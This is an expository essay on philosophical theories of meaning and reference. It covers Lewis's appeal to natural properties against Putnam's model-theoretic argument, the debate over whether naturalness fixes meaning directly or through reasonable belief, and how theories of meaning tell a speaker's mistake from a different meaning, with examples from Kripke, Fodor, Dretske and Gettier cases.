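Williams also offers a reason why eligibility should matter to meaning. In 1975, before he adopted natural properties, Lewis held that the correct account of the words in a language is the best theory of that language by our usual standards for theories. He worried that this made meaning depend on our tastes. A language of natural predicates later gave him an objective standard for measuring simplicity. The complexity of a whole interpretation stated in that language is, apart from a constant, the sum of the lengths of its definitions. On this account, we prefer gold to "gold or lump 8" for the same reason that a scientist prefers a smooth curve that misses one point to a contorted one that passes through every point.

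### Is the constraint "just more theory"?

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam objected to causal theories of reference with an argument he could use against any further constraint on reference. Adding a causal theory of reference to the language of science, he wrote, is "just adding more theory". The enlarged theory still has many models, and "causes" has different extensions in different models, unless some "metaphysical glue" already attaches the word to one relation.

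The same reply seems to work against eligibility. Suppose we add the sentence "The extension of 'gold' is eligible" to the prospector's theory. The second interpreter still takes "gold" to apply to lumps 1 to 8, and he takes "eligible" to apply to a collection of classes that includes the class of those lumps. The new sentence is then true, and the prospector is still right about every lump. The interpreter can reinterpret anything else we add about natural properties or joints in nature in the same way.

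Lewis answered that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires the extension of "gold" to be eligible, not that a sentence containing the word "eligible" be true. The class of lumps 1 to 8 is a poor candidate whatever anyone uses "eligible" to mean. Similarly, if a law requires a bridge to carry ten tonnes, an engineer can't comply by painting "This bridge carries ten tonnes" on a weak bridge and announcing that "tonne" on his signs means a kilogram.

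Lewis allowed that the distinction may still look suspicious, and he traced part of the suspicion to the rules of debate. A challenger asks how words can have determinate reference. The respondent describes a constraint, and the challenger asks how the words in that description got their reference. Lewis conceded that a respondent who repeats his answer "begs the question and loses". Any new answer meets the same challenge. But the respondent's account may still be true, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint it describes. Lewis credited this diagnosis to Michael Devitt, who had made the point in defence of a causal constraint.

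Lewis took another doubt more seriously, about what makes a theory of reference true. He denied that we make it true by deciding to use language in a certain way. If we did, Putnam would be right, because our decision would be something we say or think, and so one more part of the theory that needs interpreting. Lewis took the main lesson of Putnam's argument to be that what we say and think settles neither what we refer to nor the prior question of how reference is settled. He also warned that the term "intended interpretation" is misleading, because the speaker's intentions do not establish the eligibility constraint.

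Putnam made an exception that weakens his reply. He allowed that the problem disappears for philosophers who think the mind has a special power to grasp its objects, though he considered such powers bad science. Lewis saw no reason to exempt these philosophers, since an interpreter who can reinterpret "causes" can reinterpret "grasps" in the same way. If Putnam's answer is that the power itself attaches words to things, whatever the word "grasps" means, then he is drawing the same distinction as Lewis. They then disagree only about whether eligibility is any more respectable than a special mental power. Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are elite, so anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts a distinction between elite properties and the rest.

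The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) credits Michael Resnik with another argument for Lewis's distinction, one that does not mention natural properties. Putnam assumed that a model meets every theoretical constraint if it makes every sentence of the ideal theory true. Resnik pointed out that this follows only if the theory can express every condition that its models meet, and it cannot. Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. So no sentence of the theory expresses the condition that a model should make all of the theory's sentences true. Yet models can meet this condition, and Putnam himself imposed it. Meeting a condition is therefore not the same as making a statement of it true.

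A result in set theory seems to illustrate the distinction, but the two sides read it differently. One theorem of set theory states that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, set theory also has a model, if it is consistent, with no more members than there are whole numbers. The first theorem is true even in this small model. Lewis's supporters can say that the model makes the sentence true by changing its meaning, and that the model contains no larger infinity. But the logician Thoralf Skolem and his followers had concluded that notions such as "larger infinity" have no fixed meaning, and Putnam agreed, so the example will not persuade anyone who already accepts Putnam's view.

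According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now appear to think that Lewis and Resnik are right, though Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have each defended versions of Putnam's argument. Putnam himself eventually rejected its conclusion. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes him in 2015 accepting that a theory could be ideal as far as we can tell and still be false, and adding that "'Realism and Reason' was wrong". The notes suggest that he changed his mind because of statements about the past, whose truth does not depend on whether anyone will ever be able to check them. He was therefore not endorsing eligibility when he rejected the conclusion.

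Whether Lewis begs the question depends on what Putnam's argument was meant to do. If the realist has to convince someone who doubts that any word has a determinate referent, then Lewis does beg the question, as he admitted. But Putnam set out to show that realism fails on its own assumptions. To do that, he has to grant the realist's view of the world, including the view that some classes are objectively better candidates for reference than others, and show that realism still fails. Lewis's answer to this version of the challenge is fair, because if some classes are better candidates, then some theories are false on every eligible interpretation.

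The answer is also so general that Devitt could use it for causes just as Lewis could for eligibility, so it doesn't show that eligibility is the actual constraint. Lewis was confident that some constraint exists, "whether or not we can find out what it is", but he was more tentative about eligibility, the kind he was inclined to favour. He was also working within Putnam's picture of language as a body of theory, although he thought it better to start with the contents of thought. *Lewis on magnetism* argues that he did not see the problem as a challenge to his own view.

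In *Putnam's Paradox: Metaphysical Realism Revamped and Evaded* (1997), Bas van Fraassen answers Putnam without appealing to natural classes. He argues that we can specify an interpretation that assigns things in the world to our words only if we can describe those things, and that if we can describe them, we can also tell right assignments from wrong ones. For example, an interpretation of our language is wrong unless it assigns the set of cats to "cat", and we can say so in the same words that Putnam needs to state his argument. A theory that is true on some interpretation may therefore still be false, because every interpretation that makes it true may assign the wrong set to "cat".

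This explains how we can say that a theory in our own language might be false. Anyone who shares the prospector's language can add that "gold" refers to gold, that lump 8 is pyrite, and that the prospector is mistaken. But van Fraassen restricted the remedy to our own language. Anthropologists studying recordings of an unknown language cannot use this remedy, and he thought it obvious that they might never find a unique translation. Similarly, an interpreter who is unsure whether the prospector uses "gold" as other people do cannot assume that the prospector's word refers to gold.

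## Does naturalness work on words directly or through what it is reasonable to believe?

Near the end of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis objected that Putnam's picture of language as a body of theory covers "the language of the encyclopedia" but leaves out the language of the pub, where meaning seems to depend on what people intend and expect of one another. He thought the objection made little difference, because a similar problem arises for thought, so he set language aside and asked what gives a person's beliefs and desires their content.

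Lewis started from the causal role of a person's inner states, including what causes them, how they affect one another and what behaviour they produce. If round things in front of someone's eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Lewis argued that constraints of this kind, which he called principles of fit, still leave far too many interpretations.

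### Swapping worlds

To show this, Lewis reduced an interpretation to two functions. The credence function C gives each possible world a probability, which represents how likely the subject thinks it is before any evidence arrives. The value function V gives each world a number for how much the subject wants it to be the actual one. When evidence E arrives, the subject rules out the worlds that conflict with E and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The expected value of an action A is then an average over the remaining worlds in which she does A:

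expected value of A after E = Σ C(w | A and E) × V(w)

C and V rationalise an action if no alternative has a higher expected value. They fit the subject if, whatever evidence she received, she would do something that they rationalise.

Suppose a collector can pay to protect a seam of emeralds that nobody will ever see. In one world where she pays, the emeralds are green, and in another they are blue. Everything she ever observes or does is the same in both, so the two worlds are equivalent in Lewis's sense. The table gives two interpretations of her and the credences each assigns her, assuming she pays.

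| Interpretation | C (green, blue) | V (green, blue) | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9, 0.1) | (10, 0) | 9 |
| Second | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 10) | 9 |

If keeping her money has a value of 6 whatever colour the emeralds are, both interpretations predict that she will pay. But on the first she expects and hopes that the unseen emeralds are green, while on the second she expects and hopes that they are blue, and so believes that all emeralds are grue.

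The proof generalises this example. Swapping two equivalent worlds exchanges their credences and their values together, so the pair's total credence and its sum of credence times value stay the same. The subject has the same evidence and acts in the same way in both worlds, so no evidence she gets and no action she takes could rule out one and leave the other. Every expected value therefore stays the same after any evidence, and if the first interpretation fits, so does the second. Lewis noted that any ordinary world has equivalents in which the usual regularities break down wherever the subject isn't looking. It also has equivalents in which everything she never observes is horrible. With enough swaps, an interpreter can represent a sensible and kind person as believing in the first sort of world or longing for the second.

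Asking a person what she thinks doesn't settle which interpretation of her is correct. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines that Mary orders mushroom soup and an interpreter proposes that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Mary says that she wants ordinary soup, but the interpreter can reply that she thinks "ordinary soup" means soup that does this.

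Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, found that Lewis's version depends on a theory of rational choice that Lewis rejected. The formula above belongs to evidential decision theory, which uses the credences the subject would have on learning that she had done A. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, which uses her overall credences about anything her action cannot affect, such as the colour of buried emeralds. Suppose the collector thinks she is as likely to pay as not, and we swap only the two worlds in which she pays. Her credence that the emeralds are green is still 0.9 given that she keeps her money, but is now 0.1 given that she pays, so her overall credence is 0.5. Causal decision theory then gives paying a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so the new interpretation wrongly predicts that she will keep her money.

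Williams also repairs the argument by swapping whole hypotheses about the background. If we also swap the worlds in which she keeps her money, her overall credence in blue emeralds is 0.9, and paying is worth 9 again. The argument therefore works on either theory of choice. Williams pictures each person inside a bubble, the part of the world that determines what evidence they receive and what they do. On a generous view of what people perceive, the bubble is larger and perhaps includes the stars they can see, but fit still leaves open what they believe about everything outside it.

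### Sophisticated charity and deceptive conditions

Lewis's remedy was sophisticated charity, which treats some starting credences and basic values as more reasonable than others before any evidence. Naturalness helps determine which are more reasonable, because Lewis thought it reasonable to expect unseen emeralds to be green and unreasonable to expect them to be grue. Similarly, the interpreter should presume that people want a long life, rather than that they want one unless they were born on a Monday.

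The presumption can be overturned. By default, the pupil doing sums intends to add. She could intend the contrived rule instead, but only if she said or thought something that fit it better, such as deciding to follow it to tease philosophers. Lewis thought that the presumption helps determine what people believe, and didn't offer it as a psychological discovery about which properties interest them. We therefore can't find out people's beliefs first and then check whether the presumption was right.

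Elliott points out that naturalness is only one part of Lewis's principle of charity. Charity also rules out certain basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud, and limits which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence. On Elliott's reading, fit comes first, and these presumptions are mainly used to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Naturalness would then matter less than it does in the scores for the prospector, where a natural meaning could score higher than one that fit better.

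Reasonable people can have misleading evidence, so sophisticated charity requires the interpreter to attribute error to a subject who, in Lewis's words, "has lived under deceptive conditions".

Suppose a guest spends a night in a room with white walls and hidden red lamps. The walls look red to her, and she leaves before dawn without learning about the lamps. Before she came in, she gave a probability of 0.1 to red walls in ordinary light and 0.001 to white walls under hidden red lamps. She gave the rest to possibilities in which the walls would not look red. When she sees that the walls look red, she rules out all but the first two possibilities. Her credence that the walls are red reasonably rises to 0.1 / 0.101, or about 99%, even though they are white.

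A crudely charitable interpreter looks for an interpretation on which she is right. He can get one by swapping her two starting credences, along with the values of the worlds concerned. On his interpretation, she is about 99% sure, correctly, that the walls are white and that hidden lamps are making them look red. She would be astonished if someone showed her the lamps, but he can accommodate this by swapping only worlds in which nobody ever does. She is then almost sure both that there are lamps and that she will never find out about them, so she would still be astonished to see them.

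Under sophisticated charity, we reject this interpretation and attribute the false belief to her. Nothing in her life gave her a reason to start out thinking that hidden lamps were a hundred times more likely than red walls. Naturalness has little to do with this, since neither a white wall nor a red lamp is gerrymandered. It matters more when the rival belief is itself gerrymandered, as with the grue emeralds.

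The verdict of sophisticated charity depends on the speaker's evidence. Suppose the electrician who installed the lamps says that the walls are red tonight. It would be unreasonable for him to believe that they are red in daylight too, so sophisticated charity favours taking him to mean that they look red. He is then right under both sophisticated and crude charity.

### From beliefs to words

Lewis developed an account of how beliefs give sentences their meaning long before he adopted natural properties. On this account, a language depends on a convention of truthfulness and trust. English speakers try to say "It's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of each other, so a hearer can treat the remark as evidence of rain. The convention consists of what people believe, intend and expect, and it applies to whole sentences without specifying what each word refers to.

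Weatherson uses this account in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* to explain why "green" doesn't mean grue. Suppose a woman has seen many green emeralds and tells a friend that all emeralds are green. If "green" meant grue in their language, the friend would come to believe that the emeralds nobody has seen are blue. But he knows that she has never seen any of those, so the belief would be absurd. We should not attribute such absurdity without a reason, so we should conclude that "green" doesn't mean grue in their language. The explanation uses naturalness only to decide which beliefs are reasonable, without a separate rule that words must refer to natural properties.

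On this indirect route, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, which affects what people believe, which affects what their sentences mean. On the direct route, used for the prospector's scores, the interpreter weighs naturalness against the use of each word.

### Which route did Lewis take?

For years most philosophers took Lewis to hold the direct view, often summarized as "meaning is use plus naturalness." Drobňák (2018), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, describes Theodore Sider's version, in which an interpreter first finds the properties that fit the use of a predicate well enough and then chooses the most natural of them. Stalnaker also took Lewis to be a global descriptivist, but noticed a tension between that position and Lewis's refusal to explain thought on the model of language.

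Schwarz denied that Lewis held the direct view, and thought Lewis's theory could drop naturalness with little loss. He argued that global descriptivism is too poor a theory for Lewis to have believed. A community might have only three sentences, for rain, snow and sunshine, and use them successfully to report the weather. Their total theory on a given day might be that it is snowing, and requiring that sentence to be true would hardly settle what it means. Global descriptivism also ignores conventions, which Lewis had made central to language and still used to describe it after 1984. Schwarz notes that Lewis's 1986 summary of his philosophy of language doesn't mention naturalness.

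According to Schwarz, Lewis defended the direct view in *Putnam's Paradox* to show how to escape Putnam's conclusion on Putnam's own terms. In the same paper, Lewis referred readers to *New Work* for the problem as it arises for thought. He often strengthened theories that he did not hold.

Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride replied that Lewis meant what he said. In their view, his earlier work explained the truth conditions of whole sentences but not the reference of words, and the direct view supplied the missing explanation. Williams describes a similar two-step theory in which conventions pair sentences with truth conditions and eligibility then helps select the meanings of words. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride also quoted letters, which they called decisive evidence. In one, from 2001, Lewis wrote that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires "reference magnetism".

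Schwarz replied in *Lewis on magnetism* that the two-step theory is coherent but is not the theory in *Putnam's Paradox*. If conventions have already settled the truth conditions of every sentence, the choice of referents for individual words cannot make a true sentence false. But Lewis had appealed to naturalness so that some sentences of an ideal theory could be false. Schwarz thought Lewis's letters were compatible with the indirect route, since naturalness still helps to determine what people think and say on that route. In a 1988 letter, Lewis remarked that he and Putnam were ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language.

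Schwarz conceded that the strongest evidence against his reading is a footnote in Lewis's 1993 paper *Many, but Almost One*. Lewis says there that some things are by nature more eligible "to be referents or objects of thought", and cites *Putnam's Paradox* without any warning that he had been arguing on someone else's terms. So Lewis was still willing to state the direct view in 1993. But when he explicitly compared the two starting points, he said it was better to begin with thought, so the indirect route is more likely to be his considered view.

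### Two kinds of naturalness

Weatherson agrees with Schwarz that naturalness affects language only through thought, but thinks it has a larger role there. He also thinks the word "natural" covers two things. Metaphysical naturalness is the kind described so far, a matter of objective likeness and the laws of nature. A property is epistemically natural if people can reasonably generalise about it from observed cases to unobserved ones, without first having evidence that such generalisations work.

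A property's metaphysical naturalness doesn't always match how reasonable it is to generalise from its instances. Colours matter little to physics, but someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green. Being an electron is metaphysically very natural, but Weatherson doubts that anyone could reasonably generalise from one electron to the rest without already knowing that electrons form a natural kind.

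Weatherson also argues from Lewis's own theory of belief, on which believing something means attributing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that all emeralds are green attributes to themselves the property of living in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, including teaspoons, so sharing it doesn't make things alike. The same is true of living in a world where all emeralds are grue. Metaphysical naturalness therefore gives little reason to prefer one belief to the other, although it takes far less evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are green. Weatherson concludes that epistemic naturalness must be the kind that matters for interpretation, but admits that Lewis never drew the distinction.

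He also argues that everyone needs epistemic naturalness in some form. Every emerald seen so far is green, and also has countless invented properties, such as being green if seen and purple otherwise. If all of these were equally good for generalising, the evidence would support every prediction about the next emerald equally, and nobody could learn from experience. This shows that some properties must be better than others for generalising, but not that they are the ones physicists discover. Weatherson allows that epistemic naturalness may depend on how human beings generalise. If it does, whether a speaker is mistaken could depend partly on human habits of thought, a result Lewis wanted to avoid.

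Weatherson still recommends "use plus naturalness" as a rule of thumb. When we already understand most of a language and want to know what one predicate means, we can look at what people apply it to and choose a natural property that matches. Drobňák objects that we cannot count on this rule to give the same answers as Weatherson's theory, because nobody has settled how to measure epistemic naturalness.

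### Where the two routes disagree

On the direct route, speakers are wrong when their use of a word departs from the natural class that fits it best. On the indirect route, speakers who are wrong have usually reasoned well from misleading evidence. Often a use is an error on both routes. If the prospector called lump 8 "gold" because pyrite glitters like gold, he is wrong either way.

Drobňák quotes a case from Schwarz in which the two routes differ. A community eats only root vegetables and one rare kind of mushroom, and has a word for both that works much like "food". The root vegetables alone form a much more natural class than the vegetables and the mushroom together. Suppose people have applied the word to vegetables 200 times and to the mushroom three times. If we score this like the prospector's verdicts, with a weight of 5 for each connective, "root vegetable" scores 3 because it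 makes the three uses for the mushroom errors. "Root vegetable or mushroom" has no errors but one connective, so it scores 5. On the direct route, the word has the meaning with the lower score, so these people are wrong whenever they apply it to the mushroom.

It is hard to say what their mistake could be. They know what the mushroom is and that they can eat it, and anyone who trusts them gets food. On the indirect route they have no false belief, so their word covers the mushroom and they are right. A defender of the direct route can reply that the mushroom reading is the better one from the sixth use onwards, or that the weight should be lower. But either reply makes the verdict on the first few uses depend on a number that nobody knows how to set, although the speakers understand each other perfectly from the start.

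The routes can also disagree in the opposite direction. On the direct route, once the prospector had called fifty more pyrite lumps "gold", he meant gold or pyrite and was right about all fifty. Suppose he had tested each lump with a kit that someone had tampered with so that it gave the same result for pyrite as for gold. He reasonably concluded that the new lumps were the same metal as the earlier ones, and expected them to fetch the same price and to survive nitric acid. On the indirect route he has made fifty mistakes, and he would make five hundred more if he tested another five hundred pyrite lumps with the same kit and called them "gold".

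A direct theorist could also count the prospector's general belief about gold and nitric acid, which is false on this reading. But that belief would restore the ordinary meaning only if it counted for more than 44 verdicts, the gap between the two readings' scores. Even then, the kit would not affect the score, although it is the reason he was wrong. On the indirect route, an interpreter who doesn't know about the kit cannot yet tell whether the prospector has made fifty mistakes or uses "gold" for both minerals.

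## How is a mistake told apart from a different meaning?

One wrong answer among hundreds of right ones rarely puts a speaker's meaning in doubt, because only a contrived meaning would make every answer right. A speaker who goes wrong in the same way each time is harder to interpret, because her answers follow a rule and an interpreter can propose that she has been following that rule correctly.

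### Kripke's sceptic

The best-known puzzle of this kind is an arithmetical one that the philosopher Saul Kripke set out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as an argument he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum, but asks how she knows that she has always used "+" for addition. Perhaps she used it for quaddition, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines as a function that gives the sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quaddition, she should now answer 5, so 125 is a mistake.

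She might reply that she was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* (2024) distinguishes two problems that Kripke raised for this reply. One is that our dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, illustrates this with numbers so large that nobody could write the sum down. The woman has no disposition to answer such a sum, so her dispositions fit addition no better than a function that differs from it only for numbers of that size.

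The other problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to drop a digit when adding long columns has a stable disposition to give wrong totals. If what she means by "+" is whichever function matches all the answers she would give, then she is correctly computing an unusual function and can never be wrong.

A defender can appeal instead to what she would say if she were fully rational and had unlimited time and memory. But we must then decide which of her tendencies to set aside. We regard losing digits as a defect because we already take her to be adding. If she meant the unusual function, a tendency to keep every digit would be the defect. *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* argues, against Kripke, that dispositions to err are no serious problem for many replies of this kind.

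Lewis accepted the naive answer that, when the numbers get big, someone who adds goes on in the same way as before, while someone who quadds does something different. He defended this by appealing to natural properties, since quadding is, in his words, "worse by a disjunction". Addition therefore wins unless something positive favours quaddition. Lewis found it ironic that philosophers had worried about finding nothing positive to settle the matter for addition, since addition wins in exactly that situation. His answer also covers a person who has no disposition to give any answer and would complain that the sums are too hard.

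Weatherson notes that Lewis later described this puzzle and Goodman's grue puzzle as the same one. Eli Hirsch doubts that naturalness matters much elsewhere in interpretation, but he is inclined to accept Lewis's answer here. In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005), he reasons that nobody makes any judgements about such difficult sums, so an interpreter has none to be charitable to.

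### The pupil who does not carry

Lewis's default applies when both functions fit a speaker equally well, but a pupil's answers may fit the odd function better. For example, a pupil who never carries adds the units and writes down only the last digit of the result, then adds the tens and writes that total in front.

| Sum | Addition | Quaddition | The pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
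| 27 + 35 | 62 | 62 | 52 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 115 |

There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 45 of them add up to ten or more. So if she adds every pair of two-digit numbers, 45% of her answers will be wrong, each by exactly ten. The rule "add without carrying" fits every answer she gives.

This rival therefore has something in its favour. It also lacks the fault that Lewis found in quaddition, because it isn't disjunctive. It applies the same short instruction to every sum, and it has one step fewer than the method schools teach for addition. Computers constantly use a close relative of it called "exclusive or", which adds binary numbers while dropping every carry. This is one of the simplest operations a processor performs.

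We still have a reason to think addition is more natural. The result of the pupil's rule depends on how we write the numbers, while their sum doesn't. In base eight, we write 27 as 33 and 35 as 43. Adding the digits gives 76, which is base eight for 62, so the rule now gives the right answer. Addition is the better candidate if "+" stands for an operation on numbers, but the pupil's rule is quite natural if she treats "+" as an instruction for manipulating digits, and we don't yet know which she is doing.

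Even if naturalness gives addition an advantage, that advantage may not last. On the score used for the prospector, an advantage worth 20 errors would be gone after about 45 sums. So naturalness alone isn't enough to show that she is mistaken.

We learn more from how she responds to correction. Suppose we give her a pile of 27 counters and a pile of 35 and ask how many there are altogether. She counts 62, looks at her exercise book and crosses out 52. If we interpret her so that 52 was correct, she was wrong to cross it out. She therefore made a mistake on either interpretation, and we only have to decide whether she made it when she wrote 52 or when she crossed it out.

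Hirsch calls his principle for such cases charity to retraction. We should presume that people's judgements improve when they get more evidence, and so prefer interpretations on which their retractions are right. In his example, a table holds eighteen rows of seven coins and someone concludes that there are 146. The right number is 126, and the speaker would withdraw his answer if he counted. Hirsch takes this to show that anyone who disagrees with the speaker is disagreeing about the coins, not about the meaning of a word.

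A second pupil might count the same counters, agree that there are 62, and still insist that 27 + 35 is 52. If counting, sharing and giving change never make her reconsider, we should conclude that she isn't using "+" for addition. Her answers are the same as the first pupil's, but she has no false belief about how many counters there are.

Teachers can also correct pupils about words. Hirsch knows someone who claims that an ordinary drinking glass is a kind of cup. She presumably knows as much about glasses as anyone, and would withdraw the claim only on learning how other people use "cup". Hirsch doesn't count withdrawing it for that reason as evidence of a mistake about cups. If everyone talked as she does, she would have no other usage to discover and would never withdraw the claim, so he classifies the dispute as merely verbal.

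Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a patient who thinks the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. On Burge's view, the patient had a false belief about arthritis because he was relying on the community's concept, even though he understood it incompletely. By the same reasoning, a pupil who means by "+" whatever her teacher means is wrong about 27 + 35 even before anyone checks her answer with counters.

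The pupil's acceptance of correction is itself only a disposition, and a confident classmate might talk her out of a right answer. To tell whether she is responding to evidence or to pressure, the interpreter has to judge what it is reasonable for her to believe. Correction also doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask whether "count" means counting or "quounting", Kripke's contrived procedure that gives 5 for large enough heaps. We then need Lewis's default again, this time for "count". In the pupil's case, naturalness helps to fix the meanings of the words we use to describe the evidence, and her retraction shows that 52 was a mistake.

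### Horses and cows on dark nights

Causal theories of meaning have a similar difficulty with regular errors. In the simplest version, a word means whatever reliably causes a speaker to use it. Suppose a woman says "horse" when she sees a horse, but also when she sees a cow on a dark night. If both reliably cause her to say it, then on this theory her word means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she is right every time. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

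Fred Dretske proposed a way to tell a mistake from a different meaning in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He distinguished the period when someone is learning a word from the period afterwards. Her teachers correct her as she learns, until only horses cause her to say "horse". That fixes the word's meaning, so she can later apply it falsely. Fodor objected that the line between the two periods isn't sharp, and that the proposal ignores what the learner would have done in other circumstances. If a cow had wandered past in the dark during her lessons, she would have called it a horse then too.

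Dretske's later paper *Misrepresentation* (1986) explains error through biological function, using the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets align with the Earth's field and lead the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. A bar magnet can lead them up into that water, which kills them. If the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented the water. But if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have misrepresented nothing. Dretske recognised this difficulty, and naturalness doesn't remove it, because the direction of a magnetic field is at least as natural a property as being low in oxygen.

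Naturalness handles the horse case better. Horses share an anatomy and ancestry, while cows on dark nights have far more in common with other cows than with horses. "Horse" is therefore a more eligible meaning than "horse or cow on a dark night". On the direct route, however, a speaker in a district with long nights and many cows might misapply the word often enough to outweigh this advantage. The indirect route gives a more stable answer. For someone who lives among horses, a large shape by a gate is good evidence of a horse. She expects the animal to neigh, and she will take back what she said when she sees it in daylight. It would therefore be unreasonable to attribute to her only the belief that it was either a horse or a cow on a dark night.

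Fodor wanted an answer that didn't mention beliefs or meanings, since those were what he was trying to explain. He gave one in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). Cows on dark nights cause the woman to say "horse" only because horses do. If horses no longer caused her to use the word, cows wouldn't either. But if she got a better lamp and stopped mistaking cows for horses, horses would still cause her to say "horse". The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, but not the reverse. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a word means the things whose connection with it doesn't depend on its connection with anything else in this way.

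Both approaches count the woman as mistaken, but they can disagree about other speakers. An apprentice might learn the word "gold" from a tray of mixed gold and pyrite. Neither mineral prompts him to use the word only because the other does, so on Fodor's account his word covers both. On Lewis's account, the more natural meaning has an advantage, so he may be wrong to call pyrite gold. But it isn't obvious that he is wrong, since jewellers use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and aren't thought to be mistaken about either.

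Asymmetric dependence is also less helpful with the pupil, because her right and wrong answers come from the same procedure and neither depends on the other. The theory may also be circular in the case of the cow. The obvious explanation for the dependence is that the woman takes the cow to be a horse, which already attributes a false belief to her. Fodor replied that the theory requires only that the dependence exist, whatever explains it. That makes the theory less circular, but an interpreter would still find it hard to establish the dependence without asking what she thought she saw.

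### Can nearly everyone be wrong about knowledge?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes Kripke's book as offering a sceptical solution to the puzzle. Roughly, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree well enough with everyone else's. This lets us call her wrong when she departs from them, but it doesn't tell us what would make everyone wrong. A whole community has nobody outside it to correct it the way a teacher corrects a pupil. Wright (1984) concludes that a community has no better claim to objective meaning than a person speaking alone, although its agreement can support a "thinner" notion of correct usage.

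People seem to have made shared mistakes in classifying things. Many once said that whales are fish and that the sun is not a star. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, holds that these claims were simply false. People could have discovered the mistake about whales without learning anything new about whales, just by learning that most of the things they called fish had something more important in common than living in water.

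Weatherson uses such cases to defend the now unpopular theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Many philosophers once accepted this theory, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In a simpler case of the same kind, a traveller looks at a station clock that has always been reliable and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but nearly everyone judges that he doesn't know the time.

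Weatherson argues that knowledge may be justified true belief and that nearly everyone may be wrong to think otherwise. He adopts the direct view, which weighs use against naturalness. The justified true belief analysis conflicts with our judgements about a large class of cases, but it defines knowledge in terms of a few simple and significant features. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a better definition, but in Weatherson's opinion the rivals don't fit our judgements much better and are arguably much less natural. He infers that no other reasonably natural relation is close to the way we use "know", so justified true belief may be the best candidate even if it doesn't match that use closely. He calls this possible, "although perhaps not likely".

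An opponent may object that if Weatherson persuaded us all to say that the traveller knows the time, he would only have changed what we mean by "know". Weatherson replies that if every change in use were a change in meaning, nobody could ever have been wrong about who knows what. He proposes that two parties disagree about the facts if the same meaning is the best candidate for both their words, and only about words if different meanings are best. Because natural properties are scarce, two people's use of a word must differ a good deal before they mean different things by it.

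Weatherson illustrates the test with an example from Robert Cummins, in which a child is learning the word "fair". If the child says that it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we suspect his politics. If he says it is fair that dreams are purple, we suspect he doesn't mean what we mean by "fair". The test gives the right result for both remarks. It also leaves borderline cases, and Weatherson thinks it should, because it is often vague whether a dispute is about facts or meanings.

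He also shows that widespread error about knowledge is possible. Many people find these four claims plausible:

- Two people with the same evidence know the same things.
- We know many things about the world around us.
- Some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, but few true beliefs about their surroundings.
- Whatever anyone knows is true.

The first two claims imply that the victims know as much about their surroundings as we do about ours. The fourth implies that everything they know is true, which contradicts the third. So anyone who accepts all four is wrong about at least one of them, at least if knowing something involves believing it. But this doesn't show that we are wrong about the traveller.

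Weatherson himself reports a good objection from Peter Klein. Some justified beliefs are true by coincidence, like the traveller's, while in others the justification is connected with the truth. Justified true belief may be only the disjunction of these two different conditions. If so, it isn't very natural, and there is no reason to prefer it to our own judgements. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight. If the argument is right, it also shows that combining natural properties doesn't always produce a natural property.

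Hirsch would deny that there is a mistake. He imagines a philosopher called Shmgettier, who insists that people like the traveller do have knowledge and would never take it back. In a community where everyone agreed with Shmgettier, "know" would apply to justified true beliefs, and people would speak truly when they said that the traveller knows. We speak just as truly in our own language when we say that he doesn't. Each community can say at least roughly what the other means, so Hirsch concludes that the dispute is verbal.

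Hirsch applies the same reasoning to whales. People who would stop calling whales fish if they learned some biology are mistaken. But Ishmael, the narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, knows the biology and still maintains that a whale is a fish. Hirsch thinks that in a community of Ishmaels, "whales are fish" would be true, with "fish" meaning roughly a creature that lives in water and looks like a fish. On Weatherson's theory, their word might still refer to the class of biological fish, which would make the sentence false. Hirsch's verdict seems better, because the Ishmaels haven't missed any facts about whales.

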